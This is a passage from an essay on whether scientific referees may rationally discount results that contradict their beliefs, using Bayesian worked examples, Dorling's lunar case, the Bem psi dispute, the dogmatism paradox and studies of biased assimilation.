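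Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that we can often use probability theory to work out which assumption to blame when a result contradicts a theory. His main case is the moon, which astronomers had observed to be gradually speeding up. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the observed rate, and scientists hailed this as a triumph for the theory. Then Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and once it was corrected, the same observations contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and instead gave up the assumption that nothing was appreciably changing the earth's rate of rotation. If the earth is turning more slowly, for instance because of friction from the tides, the moon will appear to speed up to anyone who measures time by the earth's rotation.

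Dorling tried to reconstruct what a reasonable astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century would have believed, whereas many commentators took such episodes as signs that scientists are dogmatic. He gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about the earth's rotation a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. Together, the theory and the assumption ruled out the observation. If the assumption was false, some unknown influence was at work, and the observation was about equally likely whether Newton was right or wrong. If the assumption was true and Newton was wrong, only a rival theory that predicted the speeding up could explain what astronomers saw. Dorling gave such theories 2% of the probability an astronomer would have assigned to all the rivals together, and thought this generous.

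Multiplying these figures gives the relative weight of each explanation:

- Newton right, assumption false: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- Newton wrong, assumption false: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
- Newton wrong, assumption true: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0012

The total is 0.4012. Newton's theory is right in 0.36 of that, so its probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.897. The assumption is true in 0.0012 of it, so its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. Dorling wrote the general result for the theory as a formula:

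new odds on the theory = old odds ÷ (1 + *r* × odds on the assumption)

Here *r* is the share of the rivals' total probability that belongs to rivals that predict the result. In the lunar case, the old odds were 9, *r* was 1/50, and the odds on the assumption were 1.5, so the new odds were 9 ÷ 1.03.

Dorling showed that the assumption's lower starting probability matters much less than it appears to. If the astronomer gives the assumption a starting probability of 0.99 and Newton's theory 0.9, the assumption still falls to 0.165, while the theory falls only to 0.75. The result depends mostly on *r* being small. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory did not predict any lasting acceleration either, and those that did tended to predict far too much. Abandoning Newton's theory would therefore have left the observation almost as hard to explain.

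The asymmetry holds only where the theory's rivals do not predict the result either. Dorling therefore thought that physicists and astronomers can often reason in this way but social scientists seldom can, because in the social sciences it is too easy to find a plausible rival that predicts the embarrassing result. He gave the example of Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory would have predicted, so a Marxist could not reasonably blame a supporting assumption. The formula leads to the same conclusion. If *r* is 1 instead of 1/50 and the astronomer gives the assumption a probability of 0.99, the theory's probability drops from 0.90 to 0.08, while the assumption's drops only to 0.91.

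Mahoney's referees faced a rival theory that predicted the unwelcome result. Their opponents claimed that rewards undermine children's interest, which is what the contrary version of the manuscript reported. The worked example is similar, because a sound study contradicts the belief 80% of the time if the belief is false. A referee in such a dispute may reasonably suspect the study but, unlike the astronomers, can't also reasonably keep almost the same confidence in the belief.

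### Searching harder for flaws

A referee who is suspicious of a result can reread the report to look for a fault. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Kelly defends doing this more for unwelcome evidence than for welcome evidence. He begins with a well-known experiment in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies, and each side became more confident of its original opinion.

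A referee could discount contrary results through a form of dogmatism that the philosopher Saul Kripke described. A referee who believes that the death penalty deters murder might reason that any evidence against this must be misleading, and that it is sensible to ignore misleading evidence. Philosophers agree that this reasoning is unreasonable, though it takes some thought to see why. Kelly accepts Gilbert Harman's solution that the new evidence may leave the referee without good grounds for the belief, and so without grounds for calling the evidence misleading.

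Kelly adds that a dogmatist's opinion depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, the dogmatist will believe whichever they consulted first, perhaps because that person's office was closer. The referee in the worked example does not have this defect, because one contrary study and one agreeing study move the belief from 0.90 to 0.87 in either order.

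The people in the experiment weren't dogmatists in Kripke's sense, because they paid more attention to the unwelcome studies. Kelly explains the difference with two versions of a story about Cebes, who hears Socrates argue that humans have immortal souls and does not believe it. In one version, Cebes decides that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and stops there. In the other, he suspects a mistake, examines the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and finds that a word changes meaning partway through. His disbelief led him to look closely, but he rejects the argument because of the mistake, which would be just as good a reason for someone who believed in immortal souls.

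The impossible group sizes in Mahoney's manuscript are an example. Most of the referees who noticed them had been shown results that contradicted their beliefs, and they were right about the mistake, regardless of why they looked for it.

People also search harder for other explanations of unwelcome findings. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, someone who believes in deterrence may credit the death penalty, while an opponent looks for another difference between the states. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which plausible alternatives a person knows of, so an opponent who finds a good one should give the figures less weight. Kelly acknowledges that over time this favours whatever each person already believed. He still concludes that the resulting beliefs can be justified, because justification depends on the evidence a person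 has, including the flaws and alternatives they have found.

How long to look for faults is a practical question, which he compares to whether one has time to think an argument through before leaving for a flight. The worked example suggests that a busy referee should spend more of that time on contrary studies. In it, a study has a 63% chance of being unsound if its result is contrary and a 20% chance if its result agrees, so the same search is about three times as likely to find a real fault in the contrary study.

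Such a search must be able to raise the referee's confidence in the study as well as lower it. Suppose that the search finds 60% of the faults that make studies unsound and never reports a fault that isn't there. If the referee finds a fault, the contrary result no longer counts, and the referee's confidence in the original belief returns to 0.90. If the referee finds nothing, the probability that the study is sound should rise from 0.37 to 0.59, and confidence in the belief should fall further, from 0.70 to 0.58. A referee who searches carefully, finds nothing and leaves the study's mark unchanged has ignored evidence that the study is sound.

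*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) makes a related objection to Kelly. Its author accepts selective scrutiny from someone prepared to evaluate the unwelcome evidence generously. Without that, the author argues, the scrutiny is "vicious" and irrational for the same reasons as dogmatism. An editor would find it hard to tell from a single review which kind of scrutiny a referee had applied, since either kind may identify real faults.

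Kelly's argument supports a referee who lowers the mark because they found a fault. A referee who lowers it without finding a fault is closer to the first Cebes and needs the argument from probability instead. Kelly allows that even the first Cebes's reasoning is sometimes acceptable. When Zeno argued that motion is impossible, his contemporaries could reasonably conclude that he had made a mistake somewhere, although they probably lacked the mathematics to say where.

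### The dispute over psi

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in its field. He presented them as evidence that people can sense the future. This would be a form of *psi*, the parapsychologists' term for the supposed ability to gain information without the known senses. Bem took familiar psychological effects and reversed the order of events. For example, rehearsing a list of words normally helps people remember it, so he had participants take the memory test first and rehearse afterwards. In another experiment, 100 people guessed on which side of a screen a picture would appear, and they were right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures. By Bem's analysis, eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

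Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) replied in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that Bem's results should change psychologists' beliefs about their methods, not about psi. This applies the argument for discounting to a whole discipline. If ordinary methods produce evidence for something almost certainly false, the methods are probably at fault.

They also gave reasons that a reader could check in Bem's paper. Bem had tested several kinds of picture and found an effect only for the erotic ones. He had also looked for differences between men and women, although he said that earlier work gave no reason to expect them. Researchers who try many comparisons will find some significant results by chance, so the reported probabilities were too favourable to psi. A referee with no opinion about psi could make the same criticism. Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in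 *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the set, and that critics who called the work exploratory had failed to mention this.

Wagenmakers and colleagues gave separate reasons for a low prior on precognition. No one knows of a mechanism by which a future event could affect the brain, and casinos still make money. A gambler who foresaw roulette colours as well as Bem's participants foresaw erotic pictures could start with 100 euros, bet 10 at a time, and have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million before going broke. To illustrate the effect of such a prior, they used 10⁻²⁰, which a flawless experiment with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

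Their own measure of Bem's evidence did not use that prior, but it did depend on how large an effect they assumed psi would be likely to have if it existed, because a Bayes factor averages over possible effect sizes. Bem and colleagues objected that Wagenmakers and colleagues had given a probability of 0.57 to effects so large that no one would still be arguing about psi. Small observed effects give little support to a hypothesis that predicts enormous ones. Bem and colleagues instead used a distribution in which most effects were of the size usual in psychology, multiplied the Bayes factors for the nine experiments, and obtained 13,669 in favour of psi. The original assumption gave 0.63, which is slightly against it. According to Medical Xpress' *The odds are against extra-sensory perception* (2011), Rouder and Morey obtained a Bayes factor of 40 from another analysis of Bem's experiments.

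The table applies each factor to two sceptical readers, taking the experiments at face value.

| Analysis of Bem's experiments | Bayes factor for psi | Reader who starts at 1 in 1,000 | Reader who starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes assumed by Wagenmakers and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.06% | 0.00006% |
| Rouder and Morey | 40 | 3.8% | 0.004% |
| Effect sizes assumed by Bem and colleagues | 13,669 | 93% | 1.3% |

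Rouder and Morey thought that a 40-fold change in the odds was negligible for a claim with no plausible mechanism. But a reader who starts at 1 in 1,000 could end up almost convinced or slightly more sceptical, depending on whose assumptions about effect size they accept. The two sides may therefore disagree about how strong a study's evidence is even before they apply their priors. Wagenmakers (2018), in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, maintained that the original arguments still held, while Bem and colleagues argued that the evidence had disappeared only because of an unrealistic choice of effect sizes.

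Replication Index's *Why Wagenmakers is Wrong* (2018) criticises the sceptics for judging Bem's experiments one at a time when the important question was how strong the evidence from all nine was together. Wagenmakers and colleagues were wary of combining studies of psi because a significant total might only mean that some of the experiments had experimenter bias and too much exploration. Their doubts about whether the experiments were sound therefore affected which calculation they were willing to do, as well as how they interpreted the result.

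The same disagreement arose over a larger collection of experiments. Rouder, Morey and Province (2013), in *A Bayes factor meta-analysis of recent extrasensory perception experiments*, found that the data Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio had assembled in 2010 favoured psi by a Bayes factor of about 6 billion to 1. They were suspicious of the manually randomised studies, which showed larger effects. When they excluded these and added some studies that the original collection had left out, the Bayes factor fell to at most 330 to 1. They still found this unpersuasive, because psi has no plausible mechanism and the literature almost certainly lacks some failed replications.

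Anyone can check how a study chose its targets or whether a collection left studies out, and these checks account for the fall from 6 billion to 330. Their claim that failed studies are missing is an inference, though a common one in fields where negative results often go unpublished. The lack of a mechanism is a reason for a low prior, but it has no bearing on how well anyone ran the experiments. Storm, Tressoldi and Utts (2013) replied that they had used the same Bayesian approach and that their case still stood.

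A sceptic can also argue that no factor, however large, would settle the matter. The physicist E. T. Jaynes considered a Mrs Stewart, who guessed some 37,000 cards and was right about 25% of the time, when chance would give 20%. In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* he remarks that researchers into extrasensory perception would proclaim it a virtual certainty on such numbers. Jaynes was not convinced, because the experiment had not ruled out several other explanations, such as deception, that he found more plausible than telepathy. More guesses of the same kind would only strengthen his belief in those explanations.

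Suppose a reader gives psi a probability of 0.1% and a study a 70% chance of being sound, and the study's result is too strong to be luck. If an unsound study is as likely to produce this result as real psi is, the reader's belief in psi should rise only to 0.33%, while confidence in the study's soundness should fall to about 0.2%. Dorling's condition fails here, since psi does predict the result, and the low prior protects the sceptic's belief. But these figures depend a good deal on how often unsound studies produce such results. If only one in ten would do so, belief in psi should rise to 2.4%. The sceptic therefore needs to estimate this rate as well as the prior probability of psi.

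In *A Skeptical Eye on Psi*, Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2016) propose treating psi research as a control condition for science. If psi does not exist, other fields should not trust any method that reliably finds it. They also endorse Cromwell's rule, that no one should give a claim a probability of exactly zero, because then no evidence could change their mind. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who named the rule, suggested leaving a chance of perhaps one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese. Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for psi, which is a hundred trillion times smaller.

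Bem conceded the sceptics' basic point before any of them replied. In a passage of his 2011 article that Bem and colleagues reprint, he wrote that a reader with a low prior for psi might more logically suspect a hidden flaw in an unfamiliar statistical analysis than believe in psi. He deliberately used simple, familiar statistics to give readers fewer places to suspect a flaw.

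## The case that it is a bias that protects error

Critics of discounting can accept all of this arithmetic, because a referee can combine a prior with a result correctly and still have started from a bad prior. They object that referees are sometimes mistaken, and that mistaken referees are the ones who most need to take contrary results seriously.

### What a failed prediction proves

The standard that Mahoney took from Popper rests on a rule of logic. Suppose a theory implies that children who win prizes for doing puzzles will stay interested in puzzles. If the children lose interest, the theory is false, by an inference called *modus tollens*. If they stay interested, the theory may be true, but other theories could imply the same result.

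Mahoney had some evidence that scientists do not reason this way. In a survey he helped run, over half the scientists did not recognise modus tollens as valid. In another study he compared 30 scientists with 15 Protestant ministers who had relatively little education, and the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often. Given these findings, the agreement effect in scientists' ratings may resemble Bayesian reasoning only because scientists like confirmation.

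Popper's argument runs into Duhem's problem, because a prediction can fail when the study is unsound, even if the theory is true. A journal that followed Popper would also have had to treat a manuscript that contradicted the behaviourists as informative for them but uninformative for their opponents, who had predicted its results.

A weaker version of Mahoney's claim that contrary results are more informative follows from the same probability theory that supports discounting. Before seeing a result, a rational referee cannot expect the study to raise or lower their confidence on average, because anyone who expected that should already have adjusted it. An unlikely result must therefore change the referee's confidence more than a likely one. In the worked example, the referee with a prior of 0.9 had a 24% chance of seeing a contrary result and a 76% chance of seeing an agreeing one. Even after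 the full discount for possible unsoundness, the contrary result should lower the referee's confidence by 20 percentage points, while the agreeing result should raise it by only 6.

That is hard to reconcile with the scores Mahoney's referees gave for scientific contribution, which were much lower for contrary results than for agreeing ones. A behaviourist could have thought the contrary study more likely to be unsound without being inconsistent. But if a study contributes to science by changing what people have reason to believe, the same behaviourist should have rated its contribution higher.

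### Whether scientists' own norms settle the question

Discounting also seems to break rules that scientists accept. MacCoun summarises four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described. Under *universalism*, scientists judge work by impersonal criteria, not by who did it. Under *communism*, they share their findings. *Disinterestedness* requires them to put aside personal biases, and *organised scepticism* requires the community to scrutinise new findings strictly, for instance through peer review and replication. MacCoun notes that Koehler presented evidence that scientists endorse such norms.

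Critics can therefore argue that a scientist who thinks a referee's beliefs should not affect the rating of a method, but who rates the same method lower when the result is unwelcome, has broken a rule they accept. It would also be odd to claim that such a scientist was deliberately applying probability theory, although people can follow a good rule without being able to state it.

But scientists can endorse a norm that is wrong. Many of them may never have considered whether a study's result can be evidence about the study's soundness, and Mahoney's survey suggests that a majority of scientists can be mistaken about a rule of reasoning. Merton's norms don't clearly forbid discounting either. Under universalism, a referee may not mark Soal down because of his associates, but telepathy is equally improbable whoever tests for it. Organised scepticism seems to favour close scrutiny of surprising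 results, as long as results the referee agrees with are scrutinised as closely. Disinterestedness comes closest to forbidding discounting, but a belief that rests on a great deal of physics is not obviously a personal prejudice.

A norm can be justified even if following it makes some judgements less accurate. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, points out that a Bayesian job interviewer would judge applicants partly by superficial characteristics, however unfair that might be to individuals. Many people believe employers should ignore such characteristics even where they carry some information. Aaronson thinks this tension between Bayesian and normative views of rationality underlies many of the most intractable modern debates.

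A journal could adopt a similar rule out of fairness to authors, who can improve a method but cannot honestly change what they found. The rule could also help editors, who want a question about the method to get an answer about the method, and can allow for the improbability of the claim afterwards. These are good reasons for the rule, but they do not show that a referee who privately distrusts a surprising study is being irrational.

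### Two camps with the same rule

If sceptics may discount evidence for psi because they find it improbable, then parapsychologists, who find it probable, may discount evidence against it. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research*, parapsychologists have come to think that an experiment's success depends as much on the experimenter as on the participants. A believer can therefore blame a null result on an experimenter who failed to motivate the participants.

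Williams (2015), in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, argues from the parapsychologists' side that sceptics keep changing the standard. He quotes the neuropsychologist Donald Hebb, who wrote in 1951 that Rhine had produced enough evidence to convince scientists on almost any other issue. Hebb rejected the evidence because it conflicted with physics and physiology, and he called his rejection prejudice in the literal sense.

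Williams's best example is an attempt to set the standard in advance. In 1986 the sceptic Ray Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed on stricter procedures for ganzfeld experiments and said the best way to settle their dispute was to wait for the results. In 1994 Bem and Honorton reported a hit rate of 32.2% under those procedures, against the 25% expected by chance. Two years later Hyman wrote that scientists in no other field he knew of would accept that a phenomenon existed on statistical findings alone. When Milton and Wiseman found no significant effect in 30 newer studies, Bem and two colleagues added ten more, which made the combined result significant. They attributed the smaller average effect to studies that had departed from the standard procedure.

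After seeing the results, each side found a reason to give less weight to those it disliked. Either reason might be correct, and anyone can check whether a study departed from a procedure. But Williams fairly asks how proponents of psi could know that a critic had proposed a standard in good faith.

Opposite priors alone don't produce this kind of deadlock. The two referees in the worked example had priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the same contrary study made both less confident in the belief. But people's beliefs can diverge if they also disagree about how studies go wrong.

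Suppose a sceptic gives psi a probability of 10% and a believer gives it 90%. Both think a study has a 70% chance of being sound, and that a sound study finds an effect 80% of the time if psi exists and 5% of the time if it does not. The sceptic thinks unsound studies find an effect 80% of the time whether or not psi exists, because poor controls let information leak. The believer thinks unsound studies find an effect only 5% of the time, because clumsy experimenters suppress it.

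| Reader | Before any study | After a positive study | After a null study | After one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 24% | 3% | 8% |
| Believer | 90% | 99% | 80% | 98% |

Each result on its own moves both readers in the same direction, but the two together move them further apart. After ten studies of each kind, the sceptic would give psi a probability of about 1% and the believer would be almost certain of it. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. If both had thought that unsound studies find an effect half the time, one study of each kind would have moved them in the same direction, the sceptic to 13% and the believer to 92%.

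So the symmetry argument is strongest against people who choose their account of what went wrong to suit the result. MacCoun gives an example from the death penalty experiment that Kelly discussed. One supporter of the death penalty praised the researchers' careful selection of states when a comparison of states suggested that the penalty deterred murder. Another supporter complained about flaws in how the researchers had picked the states when the same kind of comparison suggested the opposite.

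A quality score can depend on the result even when nobody intends it to. In *Quality in Parapsychological Meta-Analyses*, Bierman (2015) explains how a large review gave a low quality rating to one of his own experiments, which tested whether people could influence a random number generator by thought. The reviewers had scored quality from the written reports. Parapsychologists who find an effect usually add a passage on why faulty randomisation or leaked information cannot explain it. Bierman had found no effect, so he left that passage out, although he had tested the generator extensively.

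Scoring studies this way makes those that found an effect look better than those that did not. Proponents of psi had been using this pattern to answer sceptics who said that only bad studies find effects. Bierman says he pointed out the error to his colleagues several times but the practice continued. He does not think this proves the sceptics right, and he would prefer assessors to inspect the actual experiments without knowing the outcome. His complaint also applies to refereeing, because a referee who rates a method is usually rating a description of it, and authors describe their precautions more fully when they expect disbelief.

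Defenders of discounting can reply that two people may follow the same rule even if one has better grounds for their prior. Williams argues that a sceptic whose prior comes from classical physics may reject psi "no matter the data". This is partly mistaken, because it is strictly true only if the prior is zero, which Cromwell's rule forbids. A reader who gives psi a prior probability of one in a million and accepts a likelihood ratio of a billion in its favour should end up 99.9% sure of it.

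Williams also cites the parapsychologist John Palmer, who was concerned about effects that look strong in early studies and fade in later ones. Palmer thought a prior based on the early studies gave psychologists "an excellent way" to protect "their pet theories from refutation". Psychologists might use a prior this way, but a psychologist who held the early and late studies to the same standard would reach the same conclusion whichever came first.

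Williams accepts discounting when findings conflict with relevant theories that scientists agree on and have copious data for. He denies that physics qualifies in the case of psi, because nobody can yet explain consciousness in physical terms. But that gap gives little reason to expect that information can reach a brain without the senses. He and the sceptics really disagree about how low the prior for psi should be, and a rule that lets every referee use their own prior cannot settle that.

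### The dogmatism paradox

A referee who claims to *know* that a belief is true might go beyond discounting and ignore contrary evidence completely. This is the dogmatism that Kripke described. The philosopher Borges traces the argument for it to a lecture that Kripke gave in Cambridge in 1972. Harman published a version in 1973, and Kripke's own text appeared in 2011. For a behaviourist referee it would go like this:

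1. The referee knows that rewards do not undermine children's interest.
2. If so, any evidence that rewards do undermine it is misleading, because it supports something false.
3. The referee therefore knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. People should disregard evidence that they know to be misleading.
5. The referee should therefore disregard all future evidence that rewards undermine interest.

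Each step looks reasonable, but a person who acted on the conclusion could never discover that they had been wrong. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz apparently came close to this position. According to a report that Williams quotes, he said that neither the testimony of all the Fellows of the Royal Society nor the evidence of his own senses would make him believe in telepathy, because it was clearly impossible.

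Harman answers, and Kelly agrees, that new evidence can destroy knowledge. A referee who knows the claim on Monday may read a strong contrary study on Tuesday and no longer have good enough evidence to know it, even if the claim is true. The first step of the argument then fails.

This answer works less well against a referee who refuses to read the study. Someone who wanted above all to keep their true beliefs might decide in advance to avoid contrary evidence, and would then never see anything that could undermine their knowledge. Veber treats the paradox as a question about which policies should guide inquiry, and recommends following the argument wherever it leads. People who feel sure they know something are sometimes wrong, and they can't tell when from how sure they feel. An editor who rejected contrary papers to keep readers from being misled would be choosing the opposite policy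 for them.

None of this refutes the probabilistic defence of discounting. The referee in the worked example does not claim to know anything and becomes less confident after a contrary study, whereas a dogmatist in effect gives every contrary result a likelihood ratio of 1. Ordinary referees risk treating a belief they should hold with 99% confidence as certain.

### Polanyi's theory of adsorption

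Critics of discounting often point to scientists whose colleagues wrongly dismissed them. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who later became a philosopher, was one of these scientists, but he still defended the system that had rejected his work.

Adsorption is the sticking of gas molecules to the surface of a solid such as charcoal. In 1914 Polanyi proposed that the solid attracts the gas with a force that reaches well beyond the first layer of molecules. The attraction compresses the gas near the surface, rather as gravity compresses the air near the ground, and where the gas is compressed enough it condenses into a liquid. At the outer edge of the liquid, the energy of attraction per mole of gas is

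ε = *RT* ln(*p*₀ ÷ *p*)

where *p* is the pressure of the gas far from the solid, *p*₀ is the pressure at which it would normally condense, *T* is the absolute temperature and *R* is the gas constant. Polanyi assumed that the attraction at any given place did not change with temperature. A chemist could therefore measure adsorption at one temperature and predict it at another, which made the theory testable.

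Most chemists preferred Irving Langmuir's theory, in which short-range forces hold a single layer of molecules on the surface. They believed that the forces between atoms were electrical, and that a first layer of molecules would screen any others from the solid. Polanyi had worked out his theory without having heard of Langmuir's. After moving to Germany, he defended it before leading experts, including Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, but did not persuade them. In 1930 he and the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to describe an attraction that intervening molecules do not screen in this way, but his theory remained out of favour for years.

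Polanyi's opponents had a specific objection based on the best physics they knew, so their early rejection of his theory does not look like simple prejudice. Once London had answered that objection, they had much less reason to discount the theory. Its neglect after 1930 is therefore better evidence of bias than the earlier scepticism.

Polanyi (1963) himself drew a conservative lesson, writing in *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* that the authority of current scientific opinion is indispensable, even though its dangers are "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He did not think scientists could escape the problem by claiming only that their opinions were probable, since calling something probable also commits them beyond the evidence. According to an account of his views published by Mars Hill Audio, Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to gain final acceptance, and Polanyi's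 discovery took even longer. By the same account, he believed that scientific opinion may suppress a valuable idea and that scientists have to take this risk.

Polanyi was defending the authority of the scientific community as a whole, not that of any one referee. His earlier essay, *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), compared this community to a body politic in which independent scientists cooperate freely. His defence therefore does not excuse a referee whose doubts are merely personal.

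A list of vindicated outsiders shows that referees make mistakes, but not that they make too many. Suppose that referees reject 1,000 papers because their claims are implausible, and that ten of the claims are true. Historians will write about those ten and hardly ever mention the other 990, so the list will make the referees look bad. But the list would be the same even if the referees had correctly given each claim a 1% chance of being true. To judge the referees, we would need to know how many rejected claims were false and what the downsides of publishing all the rejected papers would have been.

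The list can also mislead in the other direction, because it contains only the outsiders who were eventually vindicated. If a field rejects a true claim and nobody tests it again, the claim stays among the 990 and looks like another correct rejection.

### Against making it a rule

Koehler thought the agreement effect might be defensible, but he argued against adopting a Bayesian approach to scientific judgement. These positions are consistent, because telling real referees to consult their beliefs when they rate a method could still be unwise.

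MacCoun, drawing on Koehler, says the Bayesian defence requires referees to estimate the strength of the evidence soundly and combine it consistently with their priors. He calls the prior "an open door to personal bias" and notes that philosophers and statisticians still argue about whether subjective priors are legitimate. He also thinks that much of the bias in the experiments he reviews comes from how people estimate the strength of the evidence, and a prior cannot excuse bias in those estimates.

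MacCoun describes an experiment in which Ditto and Lopez tested students for a fictitious enzyme said to be potentially dangerous. Students who tested positive were more likely to scrutinise the test, and more than twice as likely to take it again, as those who tested negative. Anyone with good reason to think they were healthy might do the same. But the students who tested positive also judged the disease to be less serious and more common. A student who felt well might have had some grounds for thinking it mild, but MacCoun's explanation, that they were defending themselves against bad news, seems more likely.

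Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, asked 623 biology researchers to interpret scatterplots of ambiguous relationships, changing only the labels on the graphs. The most experienced researchers relied less on what they expected to see. If using prior beliefs well were a skill, we might expect scientists to rely on them more as they gained experience. This is weak evidence about refereeing, because reading a graph is a different task from judging a method, and because Doebel and Hassani found that scientists were more affected by their beliefs than undergraduates were.

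MacCoun does allow referees and editors to demand more of some claims than of others when they have to make a yes-or-no decision. The confidence they should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be:

required probability = cost of accepting a false claim ÷ (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true one)

An editor who thinks it four times as bad to accept a false claim as to reject a true one should accept a claim only if it is at least 80% likely to be true. Editors can reasonably set different thresholds, and an editor may set a higher one for a claim that would do more harm if false. But MacCoun points out that this reasoning applies only to the decision whether to accept a claim. It cannot justify two referees disagreeing about how strong the same evidence is.

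## How to tell a justified discount from a biased one

To show that a referee who marked down a contrary study was biased, an observer needs to find a mistake in the referee's reasoning, because correct reasoning can also lead to a low mark. One possible mistake is double counting, where the referee uses a prior belief to mark the study down and then uses the lowered mark as a reason to keep that belief.

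### Using the same belief twice

The death penalty experiment that Kelly and MacCoun discussed is the best-known case. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 students who favoured capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Both groups thought existing research supported them. The students read about two invented studies, one of which found that the death penalty deterred murder and one of which did not. One study compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates in the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. The experimenters swapped the designs for half of the students, so that neither result always came with the same method.

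The students gave higher ratings to whichever study supported their view, whatever its design. After reading one study on each side, both groups reported that their views had become more extreme, though the mixed evidence might have been expected to moderate them.

In a passage that MacCoun quotes, Lord and colleagues faulted the students less for their biased ratings than for their "readiness to use evidence to bolster the very theory or belief" that had justified those ratings. A student with good grounds for believing in deterrence can reasonably suspect a study that finds no deterrent effect. But because the suspicion comes from the belief, it can't count as new support for the belief. It can only reduce how far the study should lower the student's confidence.

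In the worked example, one contrary result lowers the referee's confidence in the belief from 0.90 to 0.70, and in the study's soundness from 0.70 to 0.37. If the referee then forgets where the 0.37 came from and uses it to decide how much weight the same result deserves, the result looks only 1.8 times as probable if the belief is false as if it is true, instead of 3.8 times. Confidence in the belief then falls only to 0.83 instead of 0.70.

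If the referee repeats the mistake with each new contrary study, the belief declines more slowly than it should.

| Contrary studies so far | Belief, each result used once | Belief, with double counting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Here, double counting delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. It does more damage when the evidence is mixed. After one contrary study and one agreeing study, the referee's belief should be 0.87. If the referee double counts both studies, the belief ends at about 0.94, higher than before reading either. An opponent who starts at 0.10 and makes the same mistake ends at 0.05. The two have moved further apart after reading the same studies, as the students reported doing.

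That match does not prove that the students double counted. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that this kind of polarisation is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. The beliefs of the sceptic and the believer who disagreed about how psi experiments go wrong also moved further apart, though neither made a mistake in arithmetic.

It is also doubtful how often people become more extreme. MacCoun considers the evidence for biased ratings strong and the evidence for polarisation weak. Several experiments found polarisation only in people's own reports of how much their views had changed, not in comparisons of the views themselves. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from those who start neutral and then take a position. They found that genuine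 polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently. According to MacCoun, they also found it just as common among people who had only written about or discussed the topic.

Mixed evidence is a poor test of stubbornness because two equally good studies with opposite results give readers little reason to change their minds. The psychologist Stephanie Anglin makes this point in HWS News' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025). When she gave people strong evidence that pointed one way, on topics including capital punishment and gun control, many changed their beliefs, and in many cases the change was still there the next day.

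### What unbiased referees should agree on

Double counting would be easier to detect if correct reasoning left some quantity that did not depend on the referee's prior. The likelihood ratio is such a quantity. In the worked example, a contrary result can come from a sound study or an unsound one:

- If the belief is true: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185
- If the belief is false: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

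The likelihood ratio against the belief is 0.71 ÷ 0.185, or about 3.8. The referee's prior of 0.90 appears nowhere in the calculation. The same holds for any numbers. Let *s* be the probability that the study is sound, *a* the chance that a sound study contradicts a true belief, *b* the chance that it contradicts a false one, and *u* the chance that an unsound study contradicts the belief either way. Then:

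likelihood ratio against the belief = (*sb* + (1 − *s*)*u*) ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*)

To calculate the likelihood ratio, a referee compares how probable the result would be if the belief were true with how probable it would be if the belief were false. The ratio doesn't depend on the referee's prior, which is how likely the referee already thought the belief was. A judgement of soundness does, because the referee has to average over the two cases, weighting each by its prior probability.

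Two unbiased referees can therefore disagree about whether a study is sound and still agree about how strong its evidence is. A referee who double counts their prior belief will rate the evidence as stronger or weaker depending on that belief.

| Prior for the belief | Soundness after a contrary result | Likelihood ratio against the belief | The same ratio with double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
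| 0.99 | 0.21 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

This supports MacCoun's point that different priors cannot excuse a disagreement between two referees about the strength of the same evidence, but it depends on two assumptions.

One assumption is that, before anyone sees the result, a study's soundness doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so the 70% applies either way. This may fail in parapsychology. If psi does not exist, careful researchers may have noticed and left the field, so a sceptic could expect its studies to be less sound than a believer would, even before reading them.

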